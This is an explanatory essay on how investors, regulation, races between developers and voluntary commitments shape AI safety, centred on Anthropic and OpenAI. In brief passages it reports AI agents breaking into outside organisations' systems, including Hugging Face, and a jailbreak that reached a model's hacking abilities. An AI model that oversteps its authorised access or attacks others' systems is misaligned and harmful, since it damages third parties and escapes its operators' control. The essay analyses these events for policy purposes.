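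Share prices can also reflect fear of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Chow and colleagues cite a study by Finer of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles within range of much of the United States. Shares fell further in companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles. Investors must have been thinking about a war that some companies would survive, because location wouldn't matter in a war that killed everyone. Chow and colleagues also cite a study that concluded investors thought the use of nuclear weapons very unlikely.

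Anthropic's listing makes a similar comparison possible for AI. If one of Anthropic's models caused a serious accident, researchers could compare how its shares performed with those of software companies that don't develop frontier models, but they would measure only the losses to Anthropic's shareholders.

### Investors who own the whole economy

Diversified owners also bear some of the harm that a developer does to other companies. In the earlier example, a $3 billion safety measure halved a 0.1% yearly risk of an accident that would do $10 trillion in damage. This saved the shareholders of the developer, which was worth $1.5 trillion, only $0.75 billion a year.

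Now suppose that the same investors own an equal share of every listed company, and that companies other than the developer suffer $6 trillion of the harm without compensation. The investors would lose $7.5 trillion in the accident, so halving the risk would save them $3.75 billion a year, more than the measure costs. They would want the developer to pay for the measure as long as their other companies bore at least $4.5 trillion of uncompensated harm.

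Diversified owners also have less to gain from a race between developers. A fund that owns Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic makes little money when one of them takes customers from another, but it would lose money if their rush caused an accident.

Investors' interests still differ from the public's. A fund counts deaths only insofar as they reduce profits, and it is no better protected against extinction than anyone else. It also owns shares in chip makers, cloud companies and businesses that hope to save money by using AI, so it could lose a great deal if safety measures slowed AI down.

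The fund also pays the full cost of any campaign to make a developer more careful, but shares the benefits with other investors. If it owns 1% of every company, it receives 1% of the gain. The firm that manages the fund gets much less. If it charges 0.05% of assets a year, preventing a $1 billion loss to its clients would earn it an extra $500,000 a year.

Shareholders can put a resolution to a vote at a company's annual meeting, though in the United States most such resolutions are advisory. Several early resolutions on AI attracted substantial support. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked Apple and Netflix to report on their use of AI and any ethical guidelines they follow. About 37% of the votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix were in favour. The investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft and Meta to report on the risks of misinformation produced with AI, and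 won about 21% of the votes at Microsoft in December 2023 and 17% at Meta the following May. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so no resolution there can pass without his support.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and is about as diversified as any real investor, supported the Apple resolution. In 2023 it had publicly asked boards to take responsibility for how their companies develop and use AI, and to be open about the risks. The four resolutions asked only for reports, mostly on workers' rights and misinformation, and none would have required a company to delay a dangerous model or pay for a particular safeguard.

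## How do investors' interests affect support for regulating dangerous AI capabilities?

Shareholders can use resolutions to ask an AI company for a report, but a law can require the company to test a model or keep it off the market. Investors' support for such a law depends partly on how it would affect the value of their shares, and the same law can help one investor and hurt another.

### What a safety rule does to profits

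A safety rule makes a developer pay for tests and delay its products. But if its rivals have to wait too, it loses fewer customers than it would by waiting alone. The expense may also discourage new competitors. A rule that prevents a serious accident spares the whole industry a public backlash, and a national law may replace up to fifty different state laws.

Suppose a leading developer earns $20 billion a year, and having outside experts test each of its models before release would cost $200 million a year and delay each release by a month. If every large developer had to do this, the yearly chance that an accident led the government to close the whole industry for a year would fall from 3% to 2%. Lowering the chance of losing $20 billion by one percentage point is worth $200 million a year. These amounts and the others in the table are invented.

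| Effect on yearly profit | Developer tests alone | State law binds all large developers | National law does so and replaces state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of tests | −$200 million | −$200 million | −$200 million |
| Delay | −$1,000 million | −$300 million | −$300 million |
| Lower chance of a shutdown | +$40 million | +$200 million | +$200 million |
| Fewer new competitors | $0 | +$100 million | +$100 million |
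| One set of rules instead of many | $0 | $0 | +$250 million |
| Total | −$1,160 million | −$200 million | +$50 million |

Owners who cared only about profit would never pay for the tests voluntarily. They would oppose the state law but support the national one, although the tests are the same in every case. The table leaves out the benefit to the public, which could make the state law well worth having even though the owners would lose from it.

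### Which investors should want which rules

| Investor | Rules it has reason to favour | Rules it has reason to oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a leading company with closed models | National duties that bind every large developer, especially ones it already meets | Duties that fall on it alone; orders that officials can issue without clear grounds |
| Backer of start-ups and open-weight models | A light national law with exemptions | Licences, high fixed costs, responsibility for what users do with a published model |
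| Chip seller | Rules that leave total spending on computing unchanged | Export limits and caps on training |
| Diversified fund | Rules that prevent accidents at its other companies, even at a developer's expense | Rules that slow the use of AI without making it safer |

Most of the laws described below exempt start-ups, but they can still reduce the value of investors' stakes. Suppose a start-up has a 5% chance of becoming a frontier developer worth $100 billion. A safety law that would lower that value by 4% costs the investors $200 million in expected value, even though the start-up is exempt today.

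Open-weight models are harder to regulate than closed ones. Their developers publish the trained weights, so anyone can run a copy, remove its safeguards and keep using it even if the developer later stops offering it. Companies that run their models only on their own servers can therefore comply with a rule to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model, but this is nearly impossible for companies that have published the weights.

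A chip seller such as Nvidia can supply whichever developer wins, so it has little reason to care which one a rule favours. But limits on exports to China directly reduce its sales. Wilcox (2026) complains in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has lobbied for those limits. Anthropic may believe the limits make the world safer, but they also hold back its Chinese competitors.

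### The fight over California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

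Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs many AI start-ups, campaigned against the bill, arguing that it would hurt small companies and open-weight developers. Meta, which was then publishing the weights of its best models, also opposed it. Both positions are what one would expect given their financial interests.

The positions of the closed-model companies are harder to predict from the bill's effect on competition. OpenAI and Google opposed it even though it would have bound their rivals too. OpenAI argued that Congress should set such rules and that a state law could drive companies out of California. That argument fits the example above, in which the owners lose from a state law and gain from a national one. But Elon Musk supported the bill, which would have covered his company, xAI. He had warned about AI for a decade, though xAI was also behind the leaders and had less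 to lose if the law slowed the leaders down.

In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support the bill only if it was amended. It asked lawmakers to drop a planned new agency and to limit the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had occurred. Lawmakers made many of the changes, and in August Amodei told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, counts Anthropic as an opponent, which describes its July position better than its August one. The amendments reduced the legal risk for both Anthropic and its rivals, so we can infer little from them about its motives.

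Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their cost and size rather than by how dangerous their uses were.

### State laws after the veto

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 the next year. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write themselves, so they must withhold a dangerous model only if their own framework says so. Lawmakers removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before passing the bill.

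Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Anthropic argued that without the law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete, and it welcomed the exemption for start-ups. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic was also the first big technology company to publish a compliance plan. Anthropic had already been publishing a framework for two years, so the law cost it little and stopped rivals from saving money by publishing nothing. A company would support such a rule from either conviction or self-interest.

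New York weakened its RAISE Act before enacting it. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called it too broad and warned that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and signed it in December 2025. From January 2027, the law will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the final version but also wanted a national law.

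Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed over a later Massachusetts bill. In PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic's head of state lobbying, Cesar Fernandez, praises the state senate's version for setting a higher safety standard. OpenAI objected to the bill's language on AI and asked lawmakers to consider a requirement like one in an Illinois bill.

Two more California bills deal with the people who would check AI systems. SB 813 would give developers some protection from lawsuits if a licensed private body certified their systems. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on their independence. Support for AB 1405 would be better evidence of a developer's sincerity than support for SB 813, because AB 1405 offers developers no direct benefit and could make a friendly auditor harder to find.

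### One national law, and who would write it

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without replacing those laws with federal safety rules. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Amodei had publicly opposed the ban, while Andreessen Horowitz wanted Congress to limit the states' role.

President Trump has continued to press for pre-emption. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that the company asked Congress in June not to override the states unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that such a law should:

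- cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development;
- make them test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could make those dangers worse;
- make them give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and let the evaluator publish its disagreements;
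- provide a way to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

The computing threshold is a tenth of California's. The spending test would cover a well-funded rival with few customers, but most start-ups would be exempt. For the last item, Anthropic gave lawmakers a range of options, including fines, bans on release and a requirement that the government first go to court. The company would reserve the power to block models for the federal government, although Fernandez has called this an evolving conversation.

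On 9 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, cited the growing abilities of the company's own models and wrote that Congress should have "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". Two years earlier, OpenAI had told California that safety rules were a matter for Congress, so its call was less of a change than it might appear. By September it also had more to gain from a national law, because several states had passed or were considering their own laws and a backlash had become more likely.

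Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik argues that the big AI companies' proposals amount to self-regulation. That is a fair description of SB 53, which lets each developer set its own thresholds. It fits Anthropic's June proposal less well, because an outsider would judge the developer's risk assessment and a government agency could act on the result.

### When the government blocked two models

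On 12 June 2026, two days after Anthropic called for a national law, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its best products, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

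Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, and the government believed someone had found a way to reach Mythos's hacking abilities through it. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. It said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

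Amazon found the jailbreak, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it stood to lose money from the shutdown, though it also builds competing models.

In late June the government let selected organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. OpenAI said this shouldn't become the normal process.

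The episode illustrates investors' fear of regulation better than a testing requirement does, because a company can budget for a test but can't easily plan for an order that removes its best product in an evening. In the same statement, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that Congress has set out in law and that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A company could want such a law because it sincerely supports regulation or because it fears another order like this one.

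### The political risk in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, published four months later, warned that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, lists the forms this might take:

- investigations of the company;
- selective enforcement, including action that similar rivals don't face;
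- worse treatment in government contracts;
- worse treatment in visa decisions for its staff.

The company also mentioned a legal dispute with the Pentagon, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and that export controls could return. It didn't name Trump, who has attacked Anthropic and Amodei.

Lansing quotes Anthropic telling investors that the rules it advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Anthropic also warned that regulators could use its disclosures to impose stricter requirements on it than on less open companies. It still said it expected to continue supporting political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

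These warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic is making a sacrifice, because lawyers have good reason to list even unlikely harms. But they do show that buyers of the shares knew about the policy and its possible cost. Those buyers can't vote to change the policy. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders, apart from the election of some directors.

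### Investors' money in the 2026 elections

Much of the AI industry's election spending goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks dominated in 2026. The spending figures and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
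|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Andreessen and Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to filings described in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that over the election cycle, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $50 million to political causes, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, most of it to help Republicans. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*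 (HR NEWS, 2026) explains that Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors.

On the other side, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First in February (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Amodei personally gave $1 million and that Anthropic barred a related nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The restriction has limited practical effect if other donors' money can go to campaigns instead.

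The donations are small next to what the donors' companies are worth. OpenAI was seeking a $1.25 trillion valuation in December. If a favourable national law raised that value by 0.1%, its shareholders would gain $1.25 billion, more than 20 times what Leading the Future spent. Founders and venture investors with large stakes in a few companies therefore have a strong reason to donate. A pension fund has a much weaker one, because its clients would each gain a little from fewer accidents.

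The networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a prominent advocate of regulation and co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination did not go to an opponent of regulation.

Leading the Future lost funding because of the victory. Brockman backed out of giving it another $25 million after strong objections from OpenAI employees, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway said he wouldn't donate again. Both networks then spent little on competitive races. Sledge's analysis of election filings, published five days before the vote, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

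Leading the Future had less influence than its 41 wins suggest, because many of the winners were running in safe seats. In the competitive general-election race where it spent the most, two linked super PACs put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. The group also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

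Public First helped elect Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. It transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But most of the Republicans it backed lost in an election that went badly for their party. The money may have mattered less than public opinion, since two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

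Opponents of regulation can succeed without winning many elections, because a federal bill usually needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate and a majority in the House, and the president can veto it. Investors who want no new federal rules need only enough friendly lawmakers to delay or weaken a bill. Those who want Congress to override state rules need a bill to pass, so they have a reason to compromise.

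### Conviction or commercial advantage?

Anthropic's support for regulation has two common explanations. One is that its founders believe AI could cause a catastrophe and want rules that competition can't weaken. The other is that the company wants rules it can afford to follow and others can't. Wilcox takes the second view, accusing Anthropic of using fear to disadvantage its competitors and cast suspicion on open-weight models. Lansing adds that supporting regulation is good publicity for a company selling to a suspicious public.

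Both explanations predict support for SB 53 and for duties that bind all large developers. Both can be true, since a founder who sincerely fears an accident may own shares that would gain value from a rule meant to prevent one. The most useful evidence is how a company responds to rules that would cost it more than its rivals, and which advantages it turns down.

Anthropic has turned down one such advantage by saying in its framework that complying with federal rules shouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. OpenAI, by contrast, supported an Illinois bill that would provide this kind of protection. A company seeking only profit would have little reason to refuse such protection. Anthropic has also kept up its advocacy under an administration that could punish it, a risk its rivals largely avoid by staying quiet. This advocacy could help Anthropic commercially if customers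 trust it more or a friendlier government takes over, but the company couldn't have counted on either.

A limit on using AI to build more capable AI would better test whether Anthropic supports regulation out of conviction. Anthropic told investors that it supports industry-wide standards for this, and Claude already does a large part of the company's research. A strict limit would therefore slow Anthropic more than a rival that still relied on human researchers, but a rule that slowed every company equally might preserve Anthropic's lead. It would be strong evidence of conviction if Anthropic backed a limit that let slower companies catch up.

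OpenAI's positions fit its commercial interest more closely. It opposed California's strictest bill, objected to a Massachusetts bill and then called for a national law. Its views may also have changed after its own agents attacked another company. If it supported strict national rules that left state laws in force, commercial interest would be a much weaker explanation for its positions.

Companies' private requests are also informative, because they bring no publicity. Lansing cites a Politico report that Anthropic has quietly promoted its own bill, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Newsquawk (2026) relays a report from the news outlet Punchbowl, whose sources said that a bipartisan Senate bill on the dangers of advanced AI was close to introduction in the autumn when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The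 dispute would support the conviction explanation if Anthropic was holding out for stronger testing or for the states' right to pass their own laws, but it would strengthen Wilcox's case if the company was trying to remove a duty that would have cost it more than it cost its rivals.

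## Why does competition make safety commitments costly to keep?

A company that waits for safety tests because of its own promise can lose customers to rivals that don't wait. A national safety law protects against this by making every large developer wait for the same tests. Without such a law, the cost of keeping the promise depends on how close those rivals are, how easily customers switch and whether they come back.

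### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They made these assumptions:

- Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1.
- The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so more safety means less speed.
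- The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

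Suppose that firm A has a capability of 0.7 and firm B has 0.5, that both know this, and that e is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.4, its score is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. B could overtake A only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of less than 0.2. Letting A win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to B, so B doesn't try, and A wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

A would risk losing the race if it were more careful. If it raised its safety level to 0.5, B could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.3 to B, compared with 0.25 for letting A win. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. Doubling A's lead to 0.4 would cut the chance of disaster to 20%, while doubling the enmity to 1 would raise it to 80%. If neither firm had a lead, the winner would take no precautions.

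The paper's formulas also give the average chance of disaster across all the capabilities that the teams might have. With μ equal to 1, the results are:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
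| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams never makes an AI race safer. The race is usually more dangerous when teams know something about their own or each other's capabilities than when they know nothing, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close will cut its precautions.

Adding teams raises the risk of disaster in every case in the table, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

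The model assumes that disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions, so these percentages aren't forecasts. But they help identify the conditions that would make companies in a real industry less careful. AI companies publish their models' test results, so they know roughly where their rivals stand, and the narrower a company's lead, the fewer precautions it can take without being overtaken.

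Limited liability also affects e, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If they would lose all of that when a rival won the market, they would lose no more in a disaster, so for them e is close to 1. It is lower for a company that owns part of its rival, as Google does with Anthropic, and close to 0 for an owner with shares in all the competitors.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, attributes to Anthropic the remark that "you can't do safety from second place". The model partly supports this, because a company that is well ahead can take more safety precautions than one in a close race. But if every developer follows this reasoning, they all hurry and nobody gets far ahead.

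### When firms would be careful anyway

A later model suggests that a race doesn't always reward carelessness. In *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2020), firms repeatedly choose between careful and careless development and copy whichever approach does better. A careless firm works faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its own gains.

Suppose that careless firms work 1.5 times as fast and that the race is for one large prize within easy reach. The outcome then depends on a careless firm's chance of disaster:

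- Below 33%, the firms as a group gain from being careless.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off being careful, but careless firms win the race and others copy them.
- Above 78%, careful firms do better, and caution spreads without any regulation.

This is somewhat reassuring where a careless firm would soon ruin itself. It is less reassuring for catastrophic risk, because the model includes only the firms' gains. A 20% chance of disaster would be worth taking for the firms, even though it might be terrible for everyone else.

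For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks, then let them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave competition between developers or states a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. The average fell below 10% when they assumed that organisations and governments would take practical precautions. These estimates are opinions about an unprecedented event.

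### What a three-month delay might cost Anthropic

Anthropic warned investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that take fewer. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter. If the next model came late, Anthropic wouldn't lose all of that revenue, because customers could keep using the current model, but that model would be ageing while rivals released new ones.

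Customers could also leave quickly. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and the company expects this to continue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. The five largest customers provide about a quarter of revenue.

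Customers can switch to cheaper competitors. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. The Chinese developer Moonshot charges half as much for its Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models are only about four months behind closed ones, so a three-month delay would use up most of a closed model's lead.

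Anthropic would still have to pay its bills during a delay. In its November amendment, it reported about $895.4 billion in commitments, almost all for computing power and infrastructure, and the total had reached about $900.9 billion by the time it priced its shares (NDTV Profit, 2026). That equals about 11 years of revenue at October's rate. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under agreements without a fixed price (National Law Review, *Anthropic's S-1*, 2026).

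Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts early. From 2027, for instance, it can end its deal with SpaceX at 90 days' notice, whereas its $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036. Yeni Şafak puts the commitments that Anthropic must pay regardless of business conditions at $417 billion or more. Financial Express (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it must increase its revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

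Avoiding long contracts would be expensive too. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term agreements, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. Anthropic therefore has a reason to book capacity years ahead, and it then needs enough customers to pay for that capacity.

The cost of a three-month delay to a major new model can be estimated roughly, under these assumptions:

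- Revenue would otherwise have stayed at $17 billion a quarter.
- Customers who use the newest models are the ones who might leave, and they account for 80% of revenue, or $13.6 billion a quarter.
- Some share of that spending moves to rivals when the delay begins.
- Half of it returns when the new model arrives, and the other half stays away for the next nine months.

| Share of the $13.6 billion that leaves | Revenue lost during the delay | Revenue lost over 12 months |
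|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 20% | $2.7 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 40% | $5.4 billion | $13.6 billion |

Anthropic would lose less profit than revenue, because with fewer customers it could rent less of the expensive short-term computing power. But once it had stopped renting that, it would be paying under fixed contracts for machines it didn't need.

The estimate may be too low because it ignores growth. Anthropic's run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, NDTV Profit reports. Staying at $71 billion instead of $81 billion for three months would cost the company $2.5 billion in revenue, even if no customer left.

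Nobody has measured how many customers would leave, but the third quarter provides some evidence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the quarter's slower growth partly to Anthropic's models comparing less well with its rivals'. Revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, so customers didn't leave en masse, although fast growth in total demand could hide many departures.

A loss of $6.8 billion is 10% of a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace, but less than half a percent of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at its listing. Even if all of that revenue had been profit, shareholders would gain from the delay if it made an accident that destroyed the company half a percentage point less likely. If the accident would do $10 trillion of harm, a reduction of 0.07 points would be enough for society to gain, even if society lost the full $6.8 billion. It would lose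 much less than that, because rivals would earn most of the money.

If customers instead left for good, and the company lost 5% of its value as a result, the delay would cost shareholders $75 billion. To be worth it for them, the delay would have to lower the chance of ruin by five percentage points. A company that promises to delay a dangerous model therefore risks much more from damage to its future market position than from a few months of lost sales.

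It is hard to predict whether the loss would last. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within 6 to 12 months, but that customers have built Anthropic's coding tool so deeply into their software development that they won't easily switch to a better rival model. This should help Anthropic keep customers through a short delay, but it would also make any who did switch harder to win back.

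### Lenient emissions tests in New York

The best evidence that customers can push competing firms to lower their standards comes from car emissions testing in New York State. Drivers must have their cars tested, and they choose which private garage does the test. A driver with a polluting car would like it to pass, but the people who breathe its fumes have no say in which garage she picks. The state limits what garages can charge, so they can't easily compete on price.

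*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more nearby competitors passed cars more often, even after allowing for differences between the cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a stronger reason to be lenient. Garages new to the market used leniency to attract customers.

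The study doesn't prove that competition caused all of the difference, because the number of competitors each garage faced wasn't random. For example, drivers with dirty cars may seek out areas with many garages. But test results plausibly affect which garage customers choose, and this effect has been large elsewhere. In California, the economist Thomas Hubbard found in 2002 that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

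Unlike garages, AI developers can compete on price, which gives them a way to win customers besides leniency, so their incentive to be lenient could be weaker. But the penalty for leniency is also weaker. A garage that passes a dirty car is breaking the law, whereas a developer that shortens its tests may only be breaking a promise, or may not be breaking anything if it has changed the promise first.

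### Does safety sell?

Armstrong and colleagues treat safety purely as a cost to the firm. In a forum discussion of their paper, *ai arms race*, a commenter objected that developers need at least some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world.

Businesses have good reasons to pay for a reliable model. A bank can't use an assistant that leaks its clients' records, and a software company won't trust an agent that deletes its code. Releasing a model too early can also be expensive. *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it may discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense".

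Anthropic's success seems to support this argument. It presents itself as the safety-focused developer, and in April 2026 it overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to figures from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). But its coding tool may explain that success better than its reputation for safety does. Price matters too. An executive told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

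The argument is strongest for harms that customers would suffer themselves.

| What goes wrong | Who bears most of the harm | Customers' reason to pay for prevention |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer's files | The customer | Strong |
| A model leaks confidential records | The customer and the people in the records | Strong |
| A model breaks into another company's systems | The other company | Weak, unless the customer could be blamed |
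| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | The public | Very weak |

The scenario in the third row has already happened. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The victims weren't the customers who decide whether to keep paying for Claude, and Anthropic's revenue run rate kept rising after the first of these break-ins became public. Revenue might have grown faster without them, but there is no sign that customers punished the company severely.

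A filter strict enough to stop a would-be terrorist will also refuse some legitimate questions from biologists, which can make the product worse for the people who pay for it. According to thezvi, Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's record against a critic by citing its very aggressive filtering of biology questions and its delay of the Mythos model. Thezvi agrees that the choices Amodei listed came at substantial cost.

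Some safety work helps both customers and the public. Training a model to follow instructions and report honestly on its work makes it a better assistant and should also make it less likely to pursue aims of its own. Competition gives developers a reason to do that work, up to the point where customers stop noticing the improvement.

Spending three months testing a model for weapons knowledge delays its release without benefiting most customers. They have even less reason to pay for precautions around models that a developer uses only in-house to speed up its research, because they never use those models. A promise to halt development rather than deployment therefore protects people who mostly aren't customers, so the company needs a reason other than customer demand to keep it.

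## Which voluntary commitments have companies kept?

When customers won't pay for a precaution, a company may still take it because it promised to. But AI companies have worded many of their promises so loosely that outsiders can't tell whether the companies kept them.

### How to tell whether a company kept a promise

Outsiders can check a company's promise if it names a specific action and a date, and concerns something they can see.

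Outsiders can check whether companies kept one commitment from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that leading developers had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. That summit opened on 10 February 2025, and anyone could look on a company's website that day to see whether it had published its framework.

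One clause in the promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 is too vague to verify. In it, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing privacy and protecting children. The clause has no deadline, and a company that hired one safety researcher could claim to have kept it, while a critic could accuse a company with hundreds of breaking it.

A promise that can be checked isn't necessarily enforceable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires that people can observe what an organisation does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences if the justification is inadequate. A precise, dated promise helps only with the first requirement.

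### The White House commitments of 2023

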